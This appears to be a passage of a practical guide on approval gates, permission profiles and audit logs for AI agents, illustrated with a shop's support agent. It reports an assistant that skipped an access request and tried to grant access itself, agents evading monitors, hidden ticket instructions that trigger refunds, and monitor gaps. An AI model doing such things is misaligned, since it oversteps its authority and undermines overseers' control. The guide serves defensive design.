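### The basic rule

The calculation covers one type of action at a time, such as refunds, and needs six numbers:

- p is the chance that an action of this type is harmful.
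- k is the share of harmful actions that the gate catches.
- L is the loss from a harmful action that goes through.
- c is the cost of reviewing one action.
- f is the share of harmless actions that the gate wrongly blocks.
- w is the cost of one wrong block.

Without a gate, harmful actions cost p × L per action on average, and the gate prevents a share k of that. In return, the shop pays c for every review and w for every wrong block. Since nearly all actions are harmless, wrong blocks cost about f × w per action. The gate pays for itself when:

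p × k × L > c + f × w

Dividing both sides by p × k gives the break-even loss, the smallest L at which the gate is worthwhile:

L = (c + f × w) / (p × k)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful. Each prompt takes 15 seconds of a person's time, which costs 25 cents at $60 an hour. A model review costs 1 cent, and a wrong block costs $2 in retries and delay. These figures are illustrative, but the catch rates of 13.6% and 89% come from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and the 0.4% false-block rate comes from Anthropic employees' sessions.

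| | Person | Reviewer model |
|---|---|---|
| Review cost per action | $0.25 | $0.01 |
| Cost of wrong blocks per action | Counted as zero | $0.008 |
| Share of harmful actions caught | 13.6% | 89% |
| Break-even loss | About $18,400 | About $200 |

The person's break-even loss is about 90 times the model's, mostly because a human review costs about 14 times as much per action. Even a person who caught every harmful action would break even only at a loss of $2,500. A person who caught 59.6% of them, the share that Yan's participants refused, would break even at about $4,200.

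### How the answer changes with p and L

The break-even loss is inversely proportional to p:

| Chance that an action is harmful | Break-even loss for the person | Break-even loss for the reviewer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $184 | $2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,840 | $20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $18,400 | $200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $184,000 | $2,000 |

Even a poor reviewer is worth having if harmful actions are common enough. In the test by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's reviewer caught only 27 of 91 unsafe actions and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones. At the illustrative prices, those 160 reviews and 22 wrong blocks would cost $45.60, or $1.69 for each unsafe action caught. More than half of the actions were unsafe, so the reviewer checked few harmless ones for each unsafe one it caught.

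The shop can also fix L and work out how large p has to be. If staff catch 60% of bad refunds, approving $100 refunds by hand saves money only if more than about one in 240 is bad. For $1,000 refunds, one in 2,400 is enough. This supports a threshold based on the refund amount.

When a team adds a person behind a reviewer model, k should include only the harmful actions that the model would have missed. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers refused only six (0.6%) after auto mode had allowed them. With p still at 1 in 10,000, also asking a person about every action would break even at a loss of about $439,000. This is a strong argument against routine double-checking, but a weaker one against having an expert review a few production changes, since the expert would probably catch more and those changes may be riskier.

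So far, the answer has been to review either every action of a type or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to review only some of them, which is that an unchecked error can cause further errors. Its conceptual model gives the cost per action as:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how strongly errors spread. If β is zero, the optimal policy is again to review every action or none. With β at 1.5 and h at roughly a third of the review cost, the optimal policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed. Nobody estimated these values from real agents, and the formula assumes that a review prevents all harm. Still, it supports checking a sample of low-harm actions when one mistake can cause another, such as entries in a stock database.

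### Why most blocks will be false

Suppose the agent takes a million actions and one in 10,000 is harmful. The reviewer model blocks 89 of the 100 harmful actions and about 4,000 harmless ones. So only about one in 46 of its blocks (2.2%) is correct.

A reviewer with an 89% catch rate and a 0.4% false-block rate is wrong most of the time when it blocks something, because harmful actions are so rare. People often overlook this base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made the same point about software that watches for hackers, and argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits such software. The false-block rate limits the reviewer in the same way. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of correct blocks only from 2.2% to 2.4%, while halving the false-block rate would raise it to 4.3%. For half of all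 blocks to be correct, the reviewer could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 11,000.

These false blocks may still be acceptable. At $2 each, they cost about $8,000, and the million reviews cost another $10,000. The total is about $200 for each harmful action caught, which is a low price if the action would wipe a database.

The $2 figure assumes that the agent tries something else after a false block. If the block instead ended an overnight job and wasted $50 of a developer's time, the break-even loss would rise from about $200 to about $2,400. A team that can't reduce the number of false blocks can therefore still gain a lot by making each one less expensive.

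False alarms are a bigger burden when a person has to investigate each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. OpenAI faced a similar choice with an agent that reports possible bugs to developers. It wanted the expected benefit of each report to outweigh the effort of checking it and the harm from a false alarm. It also expected developers to bypass a tool that raised too many false alarms, so it accepted one that found somewhat fewer bugs.

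Following security advice can also cost more than it saves. Herley (2009) calculated that if users spent even a minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. He concluded that ignoring such advice is rational. It may also be rational for a developer to turn off prompts that protect nothing valuable, but not to turn off the prompt for production databases as well.

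### The hidden cost of another prompt

The 25 cents covers only the time a person spends on one prompt. If people catch fewer dangerous actions as they see more prompts, each new gate also makes the existing gates less effective.

Suppose wrongful account deletions would cost the shop $1,000 a month without a gate. With the gate, staff catch 60% of them, which saves $600. The shop then adds 500 approval requests a month for ordinary replies, and tired staff catch only 40% of the wrongful deletions. The new requests cost $125 in staff time plus $200 in deletions that staff used to catch, or 65 cents each. An assessment of the reply gate alone wouldn't include the $200.

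This is an inference from evidence on fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, but the experiment didn't measure how adding a second gate affected the first. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) had already argued that every unnecessary prompt leaves less of a person's attention for everyone else who needs it. The software maker that adds the prompt doesn't bear this loss, so the paper discusses remedies such as a tax on the use of attention.

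The best evidence for this spillover comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million care reminders shown to 112 clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

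The same study also found evidence against a simple fatigue explanation. Clinicians' acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time, and those who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. If overload is the main problem, removing uninformative prompts should help more than changing how prompts are displayed.

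Developers who review agents' code show a similar decline in scrutiny. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have learned to trust agents that deserved it, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

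Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a guard sends more actions to a tiring reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a fixed capacity, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. Turan used 125 coding actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge:

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
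|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, sending everything to the reviewer was always worse than sending less. Turan acknowledges that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it isn't evidence about real people. But the simulation shows how an attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a dangerous action among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 reviews and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack didn't succeed at all until there were roughly 100 harmless actions.

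One solution is to limit the number of prompts and use them where they prevent the most harm. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) does this for questions an agent asks its user. It caps the number of questions in a session and subtracts a penalty for each one, with an extra penalty for avoidable questions. Asking a shopper for their size may be valuable, but asking for a price is avoidable because the agent can find it on the product page. The shop could apply the same idea to approvals by estimating p × k × L for each type of action and gating the types with the highest values first.

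Removing requests that no longer matter also helps. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models four tasks that share one person's attention. Letting agents withdraw questions reduced total cost by between 2.6% and 4.8% on average, depending on the settings. But in 19% to 34% of cases, the person answered more questions, presumably because agents asked more readily when they could withdraw a question later. If a customer cancels a refund request, the shop should remove it from the approval queue, but it may still need a limit on new requests.

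### When stepping into a run makes it worse

Some teams use a critic, an AI model that monitors the agent and interrupts it when it predicts that the whole task will fail. If the prediction is wrong, the interruption can spoil a run that would have succeeded.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when this is worthwhile. In this calculation, p is the share of runs that would fail without the critic. Of those failing runs, the critic rescues a share r. Of the runs that would have succeeded, it spoils a share d. The success rate therefore changes by:

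p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p is greater than:

p* = d / (r + d)

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing B with r and H with d gives p*. *The threshold model revisited* attributes the original medical model to Pauker and Kassirer.

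In one set of 100 questions, an agent would have answered 58 correctly by itself. The critic corrected seven of the 42 failures but turned 11 of the 58 correct answers into wrong ones. That makes r about 17%, d about 19% and p* about 53%. Only 42% of the runs would have failed without the critic, which is below p*, so adding it led to a net loss of four correct answers.

Vasudev and colleagues tested a small critic that distinguished failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that it would rank a random failing example above a random successful one 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. They tested both methods, with and without adjusting the critic's confidence, on HotPotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (assistant tasks) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores).

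| Benchmark | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 57.0% → 54.7% | 70.3% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 38.5% |
| GAIA | 18.9% → 14.5% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 46.7% → 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | 5.8% → 8.6% | 14.7% → 15.8% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

Each cell shows the success rate without the critic, followed by the rate with the best of the four versions. Even with this favourable choice, the critic never improved results on HotPotQA or GAIA. It helped a little on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed and there were few successes to disrupt. The largest gain there, 2.8 percentage points, was close to the smallest effect the test could detect.

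According to the paper, all of the harm came from interrupting agents that would have succeeded within their first couple of steps. One agent immediately gave the correct year, 1974, but after three interventions it searched further and answered 2004. MiniMax often ran out of steps after repeated interventions, and the share of HotPotQA tasks it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

A more accurate critic wouldn't have helped much. On HotPotQA, stepping in only on runs that were going to fail would have raised success by four to eight points. Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions about as frequent as the critic's.

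The paper's totals for rescued and spoiled tasks are hard to reconcile with these results. Across HotPotQA and GAIA, the paper reports 58 rescued and 13 spoiled tasks for GLM, which should have clearly raised its success rate, but the rate stayed level or fell. The formula is simple algebra and doesn't depend on those totals, but other teams shouldn't reuse the paper's values of r and d.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, run with and without the critic, to estimate p, r and d. A team should deploy the critic only if p exceeds p* by a safety margin, and should keep it from intervening in the first two steps. In their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen failed about 89% of the time. With r at 12% and d at 56%, p* was 82%, which is below the failure rate, so the pilot predicted an improvement, and this prediction proved correct.

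A pilot this small can reveal a disaster like MiniMax's, but its estimates are rough. If an agent succeeds on 45 of 50 tasks, r must be estimated from only five failures. Rescuing two of them would put the estimate at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 85%. The shop should use more tasks if its agent rarely fails.

If d is greater than r, the paper suggests running the agent more than once and choosing the better result. This works for answers and code, but not for refunds that have already gone out.

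The formula also treats every failure as equally bad. If a failed run costs L and a spoiled one costs w, the threshold becomes:

p* = d × w / (r × L + d × w)

If a failure costs $1,000 and a spoiled run costs $2, the threshold falls from 82% to about 0.9%, using the pilot's values for r and d. The benchmark results are therefore a reason not to interrupt routine work, but they don't count against gating dangerous actions.

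### Where the calculation fails

The weakest input is usually p. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system. By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion (an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission) in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset.

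The higher rate is at least 190 times the lower one, partly because they measure different behaviour. If each affected session contains 100 actions, one of them harmful, p is about 1 in 5,300 at the higher rate and at most about 1 in a million at the lower one. The reviewer model's break-even loss would be about $106 at the higher rate and at least $20,000 at the lower one.

Asking the agent how confident it is doesn't solve this. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that an agent should ask a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of asking and L is the cost of a mistake. If asking costs 25 cents and a mistake costs $100, the agent should ask unless its chance of being right is at least 99.75%. This assumes the person is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes by whoever takes over. If that person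 is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 94.75%, ignoring the cost of any remaining work.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate, 80%, was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but only because large overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The researchers then trained another model to do the cost calculation. It chose correctly almost every time when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be, but only about 84% of the time when they didn't.

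Uncertainty about p matters much more when losses are rare and very large. If a team sees no harmful actions in 10,000, it can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. If a harmful action could cost $1 million, the expected loss per action might be anything from almost nothing to about $300. Ordinary logs can't narrow this range much. Synthetic tests like OpenAI's help to estimate k, but they don't measure how often dangerous actions occur in practice.

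The average loss is also a poor guide when one mistake could close the business. A shop might survive a thousand $1,000 mistakes spread over ten years but not a single $1 million mistake, so it should treat the single mistake as worse even though the totals are the same.

Attackers can change p as well. It may be close to zero until somebody discovers that a comment in a ticket can trigger a refund, and then rise within hours. An attacker will also choose actions that the gate tends to miss, so k falls as p rises.

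Finally, the people a gate interrupts may not be the ones it protects. If the agent leaks customers' addresses, the shop might lose a few sales while one customer has to move house to escape a stalker. If the shop counted only its own losses, it would add too few checks. It should count its customers' losses too, but it can't assume that they would accept the risk in exchange for faster service. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) argues that a lack of authorisation can't be treated as merely a penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs.

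### When to forbid an action instead

If the shop forbids an action outright, it doesn't have to estimate p for every call. It only has to consider what it would lose by never letting the agent take that action. A ban makes most sense when the agent rarely needs the action, a mistake could be disastrous, and ordinary code can recognise the action reliably.

Exporting the customer list meets all three conditions. If a manager needs the list once a month and can export it by hand in five minutes, the ban costs about $5 a month at $60 an hour. If a leak would cost $50,000, the ban breaks even when the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 each month. The shop doesn't know the true chance, but it can be fairly confident that the ban is worth $5 a month.

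Prohibiting an action is also right when the agent has no authority to take it, even if the action would be useful. For example, the agent shouldn't give one customer's address to another, even if that would settle a complaint faster.

But banning actions the agent often needs would cause the problems gates are supposed to avoid. If the shop forbade all replies, staff would have to send every one themselves, and they might soon give the agent another way to send them. The shop should instead forbid replies containing specific content that code can detect, such as a full card number, and use the expected-cost rule to decide whether other replies need review.

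## Permission profiles for different tasks and users

The shop's gates apply to every ticket, so an agent that only has to explain how to reset headphones can still request refunds and account deletions. A permission profile for such tickets can leave those tools out.

### What a profile adds to a login

A permission profile is a named set of many allow-rules, along with prohibitions and limits, for a whole role, task or environment. Each allow-rule lets one kind of call run without a prompt. A profile differs from an identity, which establishes who is acting, and from a credential, such as a password or an access token, which lets that actor into a system. The payment system may recognise the shop's agent and accept its token even when the agent shouldn't refund the order. OpenAI warns that connecting an agent to a tool doesn't give it permission to do everything the tool can do.

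In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes what can happen without a permission profile. His team was testing an assistant that files requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and, within seconds, tried to grant the access itself. If such an assistant works through a shared administrator account, the grant succeeds, and the log shows the administrator account but not the person who asked.

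### Why one list of gates stops fitting

One list works well while one agent does one job. Suppose the shop's developers then start using a coding agent, which is useless without shell commands. If both agents share a list, the shop has to drop its ban on shell commands, and the support agent can then run them too, even though it doesn't need to.

The right gates also depend on where the agent is working. Deleting a test database may be routine, but deleting the production database could put the company out of business. In Codex, administrators can make agents read-only on laptops and let them write files on development machines. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* cautions that Codex chooses the setting by the computer's name, which doesn't prove which computer it is.

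### Profiles in Claude Code

In Claude Code, a team can assemble a profile from a mode, permission rules and settings files. The mode sets the baseline for a session:

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking a person |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the working folder |
| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but normally not edit files until the user approves the plan |
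| Auto | Most actions, with a reviewer model checking the riskier ones |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval or has it already; Claude Code refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything |

Teams then add rules that allow particular actions, forbid them or require a prompt. According to Anthropic, a rule that forbids an action applies in every mode, even bypass. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* says that a team can keep its rules in version control and share them with all its developers.

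An organisation can also deploy managed settings, which override user and project settings with a few exceptions. One option makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether different groups can have different managed settings. One page describes a separate configuration for each group on the Enterprise plan, but the instructions for settings delivered from Anthropic's servers list this as unsupported. The first page is probably the current one, because it mentions later versions of the program. Either way, a company can install a different settings file on each group's machines.

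For auto mode, organisations can also edit the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic's original design had three editable slots, for the trusted environment, the block rules and the exceptions. Anthropic has since split the block rules into soft denies and hard denies, so there are now four lists. Entries are ordinary prose, such as a description of which code servers belong to the company.

Auto mode combines an organisation's lists with those of its developers. A developer can't delete a soft deny set by the organisation, but Anthropic warns that an exception the developer adds can override it. Auto mode ignores lists in a project's own folder, since otherwise a downloaded project could include its own exceptions.

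### Named profiles in Codex

Codex has permission profiles, which were still in beta in mid-2026. OpenAI's *Permissions* defines a profile as a named policy that combines rules about files with rules about network destinations. Codex comes with three profiles, which correspond to its three older sandbox modes. One allows only reading, one also allows writing in the project and temporary folders, and one removes the sandbox limits.

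A team can write its own profile by extending an existing one. For example, a profile for editing a project could start from the built-in workspace profile, make password files unreadable and allow network access to a single domain. It would inherit the workspace profile's protections, including one that stops the agent from changing Codex's settings in the project. Codex doesn't let anyone extend the profile that has no limits.

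Administrators can list the profiles that users may choose. Codex then blocks every profile not on the list, including any that OpenAI adds in future versions.

These Codex profiles cover only commands that run on the user's machine, so they wouldn't restrict a refund tool that the agent reached through a connector, the software that links it to an outside service. They also don't combine with the older sandbox settings. If any configuration file that Codex loads still contains an old setting, Codex follows that setting and ignores the profile, unless administrators have set a list of allowed profiles. Separately, OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* uses the word "profiles" to mean named sets of general settings.

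Codex also has rules that match the beginning of a command. OpenAI (2026) published two of these rules from its own deployment, which let the agent view code changes and inspect a computing cluster without approval. Each rule names the harmless subcommands, so permission to read a cluster's logs doesn't include permission to delete anything. Rules that administrators enforce can only forbid a command or require approval, and the strictest matching rule applies. Developers therefore can't loosen these rules, unlike a soft deny in Claude Code, which they can loosen.

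Codex administrators can set different requirements for different groups, but a user who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching group's requirements. If the first group's policy restricts file access and the second's requires approvals, that user has no approval requirement. OpenAI notes that Codex starts without these centrally delivered requirements if it can't fetch them and has no valid saved copy. Claude Code does much the same by default, although administrators can prevent it from starting in that case.

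### Authority for a single task

A profile for refunds still lets the agent refund any order. Task-scoped authority is narrower, because it covers one piece of work and then expires. OpenAI describes the following sequence:

1. When someone gives the agent a task, the system creates a task token that records who asked, which running agent received the task and what the task allows.
2. When the agent needs another system, its software exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and action.
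3. The other system checks the agent's call against that credential.
4. When the task ends, the temporary authority expires.

The credential should stay out of the text that the model reads, so that the agent can't be tricked into revealing it.

If the task grows beyond what was approved, the agent needs a new grant. Vuppala illustrates this with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to request access to a dashboard that shows one customer's usage. She sees exactly what the assistant will submit and confirms it. The system then records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action the agent may take, submitting a single request for viewing access. A different dashboard or a higher level of access would need a fresh confirmation. For riskier requests, Vuppala would have her confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey.

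Companies can build this from existing standards. OAuth Token Exchange lets the agent act for Emily while the system records both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests can limit a request to one action on one resource. Emily's employer still has to decide what she is allowed to delegate, because neither standard determines that. Vuppala bases his design on experience and reports no measurements of how well it works.

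Expiry also matters in an emergency, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel credentials it has already received. OpenAI recommends that security teams be able to stop the agent and cancel its credentials. If they forget to cancel one, a 15-minute expiry limits the damage.

### Three profiles for the shop's agent

The shop could divide its agent's work like this:

| | Draft only | Refunds | Account administration |
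|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read orders, search help pages, draft replies | The same, plus issue refunds and send replies | Read orders, send replies, change delivery addresses, delete accounts |
| Records | Orders of the customer on the ticket | One order of that customer | That customer's account and orders |
| Gates | None, since staff send the drafts | Original payment method only, no more than the customer paid, a daily total, and staff approval above $100 | The customer confirms address changes through existing contact details, and staff approve deletions |
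| Authority ends | When the ticket closes | After one refund and one reply, or after 15 minutes | After one change and one reply, or after a day |

None of the profiles includes the tool that exports customer lists. Limiting which records the agent can open also stops a customer from seeing somebody else's order by asking the agent to compare it with their own.

The draft-only profile takes staff time on every ticket, so the shop should use it for answers that a person ought to read anyway, such as technical advice.

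Suppose a customer asks how to reset $80 headphones that have gone quiet. The agent starts with the draft-only profile, reads the order, finds the instructions and drafts a reply, which a staff member sends. The customer writes back that the reset didn't help and asks for a refund. The agent has no refund tool, but the harness lets it ask for a different profile:

1. The agent requests the refund profile for this order.
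2. Ordinary code checks that the order belongs to the customer on the ticket, that the shop hasn't already refunded it and that nobody has recently changed its delivery address.
3. The code reads the price from the payment system and creates a grant for one refund of up to $80. No staff member has to approve it, because the amount is below $100.
4. The harness receives a credential for that grant and makes the refund tool available to the agent.
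5. The payment system checks the refund against the grant and pays it once. If its answer gets lost and the harness repeats the request, it returns the original refund number without paying again.
6. The agent tells the customer, and the ticket goes back to draft only.

The address check is meant to stop a fraudster from redirecting a parcel under one profile and getting a refund under another. If the customer then asks the shop to close the account, the agent needs a third grant, and a staff member has to approve the deletion.

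This design doesn't stop every wrong refund. If a customer lies about the headphones, the agent may request the grant and the code will approve it. Text that the agent read under the draft-only profile also stays in the conversation, so a hidden instruction could take effect once the refund tool appears. That instruction could misdirect only one refund of up to $80 on one order. If every ticket used the same list, it could keep causing refunds until the agent reached the daily total.

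The shop can test the design by adapting three runs that Vuppala recommends. In the first, the refund follows the correct process. In the second, the agent tries to issue a refund without a grant, and the payment system must reject it. In the third, the payment system's response is lost, and the customer should still receive exactly one refund.

### How profiles decay

A profile that was narrow when the shop wrote it can become broad without anyone deciding that it should.

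Broad allow-rules, such as those many users write for all Python commands, are probably the most common way this happens. OpenAI recommends rules that match a precise command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, because broad rules often remove the boundary its reviewer is supposed to guard.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that let the agent run any Python command, any shell command or any script started through a package manager, as well as rules that let it start other agents freely. Narrow rules stay in force. If the broad rules also stayed in force, the commands that can do the most damage would never reach the reviewer.

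This remedy is sensible but has gaps. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete, and its own list missed rules for Monitor, a tool that runs its commands through the shell. Until version 2.1.236, auto mode left those rules in force, so Monitor's commands could run without review. A narrow rule can also let a harmful option through. Organisations can close that gap with a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the reviewer, which adds a short delay each time. Claude Code also restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode, so it's better to delete them, which its setup command for auto mode offers to do.

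Temporary permissions can also outlast their purpose. According to Anthropic, when a user clicks "don't ask again" in Claude Code, the permission lasts until the session ends for file edits but permanently in that project for a shell command. A developer who clicks it for a shell command during an urgent repair may still have that permission a year later. The shop's grants avoid this by expiring automatically. The shop should assign an owner to each permission without an expiry date and delete any that nobody can explain. OpenAI also advises administrators to compare local settings with company policy from time to time.

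A profile can also become broader when a tool changes. OpenAI gives the example of a connector that can only read data until an update adds a way to write it. Suppose the connector for the shop's help pages gains a tool for editing them. If the profile allows everything from that connector, the agent can now rewrite the returns policy. Listing each allowed tool by name prevents this, because the new tool stays unavailable until somebody adds it to the profile.

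Even a list of names won't reveal changes inside a tool. An update could add a "send immediately" option to the drafting tool, and the draft-only profile would no longer keep messages inside the shop. OpenAI recommends treating changes to a tool's actions or input fields as security changes, and blocking the new functions until their owner has reviewed them. The shop's harness could save a description of each tool's inputs and refuse to load a tool whose description has changed. Codex's check on connectors probably wouldn't catch such an update, because it compares the connector's name and its command or web address, and the update can leave both unchanged.

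A default can be weaker than its name suggests. In Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents, a developer can mark a tool "always ask", which stops allow-rules from approving calls to it. But Anthropic notes that in auto, plan or bypass mode, Claude Code can still approve the call before the developer's own approval code runs. So the shop should have the account system itself check for staff approval before deleting anything.

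### Whether profiles are worth the upkeep

The objection to profiles is that they need maintenance. Every new tool has to be added to one or more profiles, and a profile that is too narrow blocks legitimate work until somebody fixes it. Complexity also leads to mistakes. A company might rely on a Codex profile that an old setting has overridden, or lose a requirement because a user belongs to two groups.

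Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how many hours customers spend on permission profiles or how much harm the profiles prevent. For a rough estimate, suppose the three profiles take an hour a month to maintain, and that hour costs $60. With a single list shared by all tickets, a successful attack could cause $1,000 of wrong refunds before it hits the daily total. With the profiles, it could cause at most $80 on the headphones ticket. The profiles save $920 per attack, so they pay for themselves if they limit at least one successful attack every 15 months. If the daily total were only $200, they would have to limit one every two months. A shop with a low limit on refunds therefore gains much less from a separate refund profile, though the account profile may still be worthwhile.

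This calculation assumes the attacker uses one ticket. An attacker who opens ten tickets could obtain ten grants, so the refund profile keeps the daily total.

Teams can also reduce the upkeep. In Codex, a profile that extends another needs only the rules that differ. For auto mode, Anthropic suggests starting with the defaults and adding the company's code servers and main internal services, which resolves the most common false blocks. Claude Code can draft these entries from a project's files and recent commands. A team that writes its own block rules should add them to the defaults rather than replace them. Replacing the default hard denies would remove the built-in rule against data exfiltration.

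A team with one agent and one kind of ticket can use a single permission profile. It should add a second when one task needs a dangerous tool that the other tasks don't, but not one for every employee or minor variation, because fifty profiles are too many to keep up to date.

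## Audit records and rules that only observe at first

If the shop's agent sends a wrong refund despite its gates and profiles, the shop needs a good audit record to find out how it happened before changing a rule. The shop can also use its records to test a new rule before letting it block anything.

### What a record has to contain

OpenAI asks organisations to log at least who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the action and its destination, the policy and approvals that applied, and the result. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adds the material the agent had read and its software versions. It also records the requested action separately from the one that ran, in case they differ.

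This is a complete record for the refund on the $80 headphones:

| Field | Entry | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 1042, 6 October 2026, 10:32 | Logging software |
| Principal | Customer 207, under the shop's refund policy | Ticket system |
| Agent | Support agent, version 14, refund profile | Harness |
| Task | Ticket 5518, headphones still quiet after a reset | Ticket system |
| Material read | Ticket 5518, order 8841, help page on resets | Harness |
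| Requested action | Refund $80 for order 8841 | Harness |
| Destination | The card that paid for the order | Payment system |
| Rule and decision | Refund rule, version 3: allowed | Gate |
| Approval | Not required, amount below $100 | Gate |
| Earlier attempts | $120, refused because the customer paid $80 | Gate |
| Result | $80 paid once, refund number 3310 | Payment system |
| Previous hash | Hash of record 1041 | Logging software |

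The approval field contains "not required" because an empty field could also mean the software failed to record an approval. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the records lack a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from them whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. If the shop didn't record each refund's destination, for example, it couldn't check that refunds went to the original card.

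Earlier attempts also belong in the audit record. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent then changes the email and sends it after a person approves the new version. If the log contains only the last step, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the check.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning. It varies between models, raises privacy concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to store it.

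Whole records can also go missing. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that carries PayPal's requests to AI models. The gateway first held usage records in an in-memory queue, and silently lost some when the queue filled up, the service shut down or a user disconnected early. PayPal now takes the records from the log of the proxy that handles the traffic, which also covers interrupted and refused requests. The shop can guard against gaps by storing each decision before the refund goes out and comparing its records with the payment system's list every night.

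### Detecting changes to the log

Someone who has stolen money through a false refund may edit the log to hide it. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. SHA-256 is a function that turns any data into a 256-bit number, called its hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, link their records like this:

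h_i = SHA256(h_(i−1) ∥ R_i)

R_i is record number i, h_i is its hash, and ∥ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.

Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 1042 from $800 to $80. The stored hash no longer matches the record. If the employee replaces that hash too, the hash of record 1043 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. But an employee who can overwrite the whole store can recompute all the later hashes within moments, which makes the chain valid again and leaves no evidence of the change in the store.

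The rewritten chain ends in a different hash, so the shop can detect the change only if it keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere the employee can't change. It should also keep the number of records. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, points out that the first part of a valid chain is also a valid chain. If someone deletes the last 50 records, the rest still looks like a complete log.

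The shop could email the latest hash and the record count to its accountant every night, but that would leave up to a day's records unprotected. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, suggests saving the hash after every privileged action in high-risk work, and after each mission in a low-risk simulator.

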